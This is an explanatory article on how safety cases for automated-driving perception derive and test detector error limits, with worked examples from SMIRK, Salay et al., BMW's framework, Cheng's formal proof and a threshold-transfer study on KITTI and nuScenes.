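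Under these rules, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, present a safety case and monitor its vehicles after release. The drafts rely on these duties more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs of the forum's March session. The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) similarly describes the draft as an alternative to explicit performance metrics. An approval authority will therefore have to judge whether a manufacturer's own limit on box errors is strict enough. Guidance on evidence was still in draft before a meeting in September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

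China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for systems that drive without constant human supervision, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

### From "do not hit pedestrians" to centimetres

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains one of the few perception safety cases published in full. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. Its developers followed AMLAS, a University of York method with six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. They produced 34 documents and other items. The developers kept the conditions simple, with country roads, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, always upright.

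The requirements become more specific from one level to the next:

1. The system brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The detector identifies the pedestrian whenever the radar calculates less than four seconds to a collision. It also rejects inputs unlike its training data, to avoid braking for nothing.
3. It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and places those within 80 metres no more than 50 centimetres from their actual position. In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian in at most one image.
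4. Every labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.

At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which matches the 80-metre range. The limits on missed pedestrians are less consistent with each other. If the detector missed a pedestrian in 7% of images and the misses were independent, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but the requirement allows only 1%. To meet that limit under the same assumption, the detector could miss a pedestrian in only about 3% of images.

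The 50-centimetre limit comes closest to limiting how much of a pedestrian a box may leave uncovered, but it does so poorly. A box 70 centimetres wide can lie 50 centimetres to one side and meet the requirement while leaving most of the pedestrian uncovered. A box in the right place but half as wide as the pedestrian would also pass. SMIRK's developers adapted their performance requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings and give no calculation for the 50 centimetres. The limit hardly matters in SMIRK, because the radar measures the distance and the detector reports only whether the object is a pedestrian.

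For a planner that relies on boxes, a manufacturer could derive a better limit from the buffer. Suppose the vehicle always stops 1 metre short of the box, and errors in braking and in its own position can use up 60 centimetres of that. The pedestrian may then stick out of the box towards the vehicle by at most 40 centimetres. If testers measure against labels that can cut off up to 10 centimetres of a pedestrian, the limit has to be 30 centimetres. At the last moment when braking can still prevent contact, the box would then have to leave no more than 30 centimetres of the labelled pedestrian uncovered on the side facing the vehicle.

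No detector will always meet this requirement, so the safety case also has to specify how often it may fail.

### From a crash rate to an error rate

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a way to calculate such a failure rate. They found that earlier safety cases contained claims about the vehicle and claims about the detector, but no argument connecting them. One template, for instance, gives example figures of a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and 87% of traffic lights recognised for the detector, but has no explanation of how the recognition rate affects the crash rate.

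The method multiplies the probabilities that a dangerous situation occurs, that the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and that this sequence leads to a crash. In one worked example, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and its detector processes ten lidar frames per second.

Physical analysis and simulation showed that the vehicle can still stop unless something interrupts its braking for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker keeps a car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the car ahead in KITTI frames and calculated the probability of 14 or more misses.

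| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting the two kinds of scene by how common they are gives about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the vehicle meets a stopped car every 500 metres, which gives a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. Because the vehicle covers only 1.11 metres per frame, this bound still allows one crash every 5,000 kilometres.

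The bound is pessimistic in some respects. Almost 90% of it comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed fewer cars there. The upper limit is very uncertain because there are only 67 frames, so more recordings of crowded scenes would lower the bound even if the detector stayed the same.

The calculation is too optimistic in treating misses as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector kept missing one stopped car in 1,000, the crash probability per approach would be ten times the calculated bound.

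The example also assumes that the vehicle correctly perceives everything about a detected car, including its position. To apply the method to uncovered parts, a developer would count a frame as bad if the box leaves more than 30 centimetres of the car's facing side uncovered. The dangerous number of bad frames would then be different, because a misplaced box moves the track instead of ending it, and would also depend on what causes the errors. Salay and colleagues point out that position errors caused by rain may vary independently between frames, while errors caused by a car's reflective surface recur in every frame.

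Suppose a manufacturer can accept box errors causing one contact with a pedestrian per million encounters. If the errors varied randomly between frames, the tracker would average out most of them, so errors above 30 centimetres could be fairly frequent. An error that large is acceptable in only one encounter in a million if it lasts for the whole encounter.

### The step that the standards leave out

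*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues criticise the standards for giving little help with deriving performance requirements for components from the accepted risk of the vehicle. They find that ISO 21448 suggests this step but is vague about how to do it, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done it.

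They give their own example of a requirement, that the system must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with a distance error of no more than 1 metre. Intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate it. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system whose errors are rare but never disappear.

Testing the finished vehicle until the crash rate is known would take a large fleet many years. Werling and colleagues instead calculate the risk from the components, which needs much less data if the vehicle has redundant sensors. In their example, the vehicle brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses none, the second one and the third two. Allowing for the limited sample, they estimate failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail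 independently, at least two of them fail together with a probability of

(1 · 2 + 1 · 3 + 2 · 3) / 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the combined system directly would require about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many, to reach the same estimate.

This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If a parked van hid one pedestrian in 10,000 from all three sensors, the failure probability would be ten times as high. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such pedestrian, so the test would probably not reveal the problem.

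The criticism of the standards is fair, although the people making it have their own framework to promote. It doesn't show that the derivation is impossible. The calculation for the stopped car is one example of such a derivation, and BMW obtained approval for its system. But a city has far more kinds of dangerous situation than a motorway traffic jam, and each kind needs its own calculation.

### A proof that needed two more premises

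Even a limit that looks easy to check can rest on hidden assumptions. Cheng and colleagues use software to enlarge pedestrian boxes by factors measured on the training images. They tried to prove that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians on the road. Their first argument had two premises: the enlarged boxes cover all the labels in the training images, and the training data faithfully represent the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

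They translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with PVS, a program for computer-assisted proofs. The conclusion did not follow. The complete argument has four premises:

1. In the training images, every enlarged box covers its label.
2. In the training images, every label covers the actual pedestrian.
3. If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.
4. Whatever is true of the detector's output on all training images is also true on all images in operation.

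The first three premises imply that the enlarged boxes cover the actual pedestrians in the training images. The fourth extends this conclusion to pedestrians on the road. The original version of the argument lacked the second and third premises. The third is a mathematical fact, but the second can be false because it is a claim about the annotators' work.

The missing premise also matters when engineers assign a confidence to each piece of evidence in a safety case and combine these numbers into one for the conclusion. If they had complete confidence in the two original premises, they could calculate 100% confidence in the conclusion, although it doesn't follow from those premises. Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that such a number is at most an upper bound.

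The fourth premise is even stronger as a formula than in words, because it covers every property an image can have, including being a training image. All training images have this property, so all images in operation would need to have it too. Taken literally, the premise is true only if the vehicle never records an image that wasn't in the training data.

A usable safety case needs a weaker premise, for example that boxes cover the pedestrian in at least 99% of encounters, with 95% confidence, in conditions similar to those of the test. Cheng and colleagues plan to replace their premise with measurable evidence of this kind. It is then difficult to decide which conditions are similar enough to those of the test.

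### Using a tested threshold in new conditions

In October 2026, Patel and Jung studied whether a detector that meets a limit in one condition still meets it in another. Their detector is an ensemble of four lidar networks. It reports a car only if at least three networks find it, and it measures spatial uncertainty by how much their boxes disagree:

u = 1 − average IoU over all pairs of boxes.

If three boxes have pairwise IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, u is 0.2. A second indicator rises as the networks' average confidence falls. The software rejects every box whose indicator exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the planner.

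The limit applies to the share of accepted boxes in each frame that are wrong, averaged over frames. A box is wrong if its IoU with an annotated car is below 0.5 or if it matches no annotated car. Patel and Jung set the main limit at 1% but did not derive it from an acceptable crash rate. They also tried stricter limits of 0.1% and 0.01% and, for comparison, looser limits of 5% and 10%.

They selected the threshold with Learn then Test, a statistical procedure with three steps:

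1. The developer fixes the limit and a list of candidate thresholds in advance.
2. For each candidate, the developer calculates from the selection data how likely so few wrong boxes would be if the true share exceeded the limit. This probability is the p-value.
3. Starting with the strictest candidate, the developer moves up the list as long as the p-value is at most 5%. At the first failure the search ends, and the last candidate that passed becomes the threshold.

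The procedure can choose a threshold that violates the limit only if it passes the first bad candidate on the list, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. Trying many candidates therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only data like the selection data. Patel and Jung therefore applied each threshold unchanged in a second condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes there. The limit holds in the new condition if the whole interval is within it, and doesn't hold if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the outcome is undecided.

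The tests covered transfers in both directions between near and far cars on KITTI and on nuScenes, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. Transfers between datasets also changed the detector, because each dataset had its own ensemble. The eight transfers, two indicators, five random splits of the data and three limits of 1%, 5% and 10% gave 240 outcomes. At the stricter limits, no threshold passed the selection.

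### What the transfers showed

If each frame counts as an independent example, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decided. At the 1% limit, the threshold for box disagreement failed on all five splits when Patel and Jung moved it from nuScenes to KITTI. Some changes of distance also led to failures at 1%, on one split in one case and three in another, but no change of weather did. At the 10% limit, transfers to far cars and to rain failed on at least four of the five splits for at least one of the indicators.

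Thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. Even thresholds selected and used in the same condition kept a median of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main reason for the loss. The indicators separate correct from incorrect boxes too poorly for such a strict limit. On nuScenes, requiring three networks to agree had already reduced the detected cars to 40% of those annotated. Keeping 29% of these detections would leave the planner with about 12% of the annotated cars.

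An even less useful way to meet the limit is to reject almost every box, since a frame with no accepted boxes counts as having no wrong ones. If the software accepts boxes in fewer than 1% of frames, it meets the 1% limit even if every accepted box is wrong. Some thresholds did reject almost every box, so for each success Patel and Jung also report the share of correct boxes kept.

But successive frames are not independent, and ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as an example of this problem. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis, counting each recorded sequence as one example. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were then decided, all of them successes on nuScenes at the 10% limit.

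### Why 67 scenes are too few

The reason is the size of the datasets. Suppose the true error rate is just above 1%. The probability that n independent recordings all happen to be free of errors is then about 0.99ⁿ. To rule out such luck with 95% confidence, this probability has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means at least 299 recordings to select a threshold. Testing it in the new condition allows only a 2.5% error at each end of the confidence interval, which raises the minimum to 368.

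These numbers assume that no recording contains an error. In a simple pass/fail test, a single failed recording would raise the number required from 299 to 473. Meeting a limit of 0.1% requires about ten times as many recordings, at least 2,995 for selection alone.

Patel and Jung divided the 150 scenes in the nuScenes validation data into 15 for preparation, 68 for selection and 67 for testing. Even if all 67 test scenes were free of errors, they could show only that the error rate is below about 5.4%. Each part had at most 12 scenes in rain, and even if those were all free of errors, they could show only that the error rate in rain is below about 26%.

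At 20 seconds each, 667 scenes require less than four hours of driving, but they have to be independent. nuScenes often has several scenes from one continuous drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather, so even the 150 scenes may provide less evidence than their number suggests.

A safety case would also need this evidence for many conditions at once. If it relies on ten transfers and accepts a 5% chance of being wrong about at least one, each test must be stricter, and the minimum for each rises from 368 to 597 recordings. The increase is modest, but the manufacturer needs that many recordings in every condition, including rare ones such as heavy snow at night.

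### Why good separation did not ensure transfer

Developers often judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The table shows the AUROC before and after four transfers in which a threshold exceeded at least one of the limits.

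| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Share of wrong boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Disagreement | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Disagreement | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Confidence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Disagreement | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The indicator got worse at separating correct from incorrect boxes as distance increased. It got slightly or much better at this in rain and on KITTI, but the thresholds still failed.

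One reason is that AUROC doesn't depend on how many boxes are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct boxes and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of all boxes are wrong, about 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 60% are wrong, the figure rises to 16%, although the indicator separates correct boxes from wrong ones as well as before. In rain there were more wrong boxes, and they were also spread differently over the frames, which raised the average per frame further.

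AUROC also depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged, but a fixed threshold would then accept many more boxes. The typical disagreement for correct boxes roughly halved between the datasets, from 0.23 on nuScenes to 0.12 on KITTI. At the 10% limit, the threshold from nuScenes accepted 8% of wrong boxes on nuScenes but about 25% on KITTI.

A separate threshold for each condition would correct such a shift, but only if the vehicle can recognise the condition, as with the separate thresholds for fog. A single threshold that passes the selection in every condition does not require the vehicle to recognise the condition, but it rejects more correct boxes.

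### From accepted boxes to uncovered parts

The study is a good model for testing a limit, but its limit is the wrong one for preventing collisions with parts of a car that the box leaves uncovered, because a box that covers only half of a car can still count as correct. Rejecting uncertain boxes also removes some real cars from the planner's input. Patel and Jung acknowledge that a missed car can be more dangerous than a wrong box, and call for a second limit, on the share of annotated cars that never reach the planner.

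Learn then Test works for any error measure between 0 and 1, so a manufacturer could use it with a better measure. Each encounter with a pedestrian could count as 1 if, when the vehicle has to brake, there is no box or the box leaves more than 30 centimetres uncovered on the side facing the vehicle, and as 0 otherwise. At a limit of one failure in a million encounters, the manufacturer would need about 3 million encounters without a failure to select a threshold and 3.7 million to test it.

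An independent obstacle check could reduce these numbers. If the detector and the check each fail in no more than one encounter in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in at most one encounter in a million. Demonstrating each limit would then take only about 3,000 encounters for selection and 3,700 for testing. But the manufacturer would also have to show that the two don't fail on the same pedestrians, and a few thousand encounters are far too few to show this directly.
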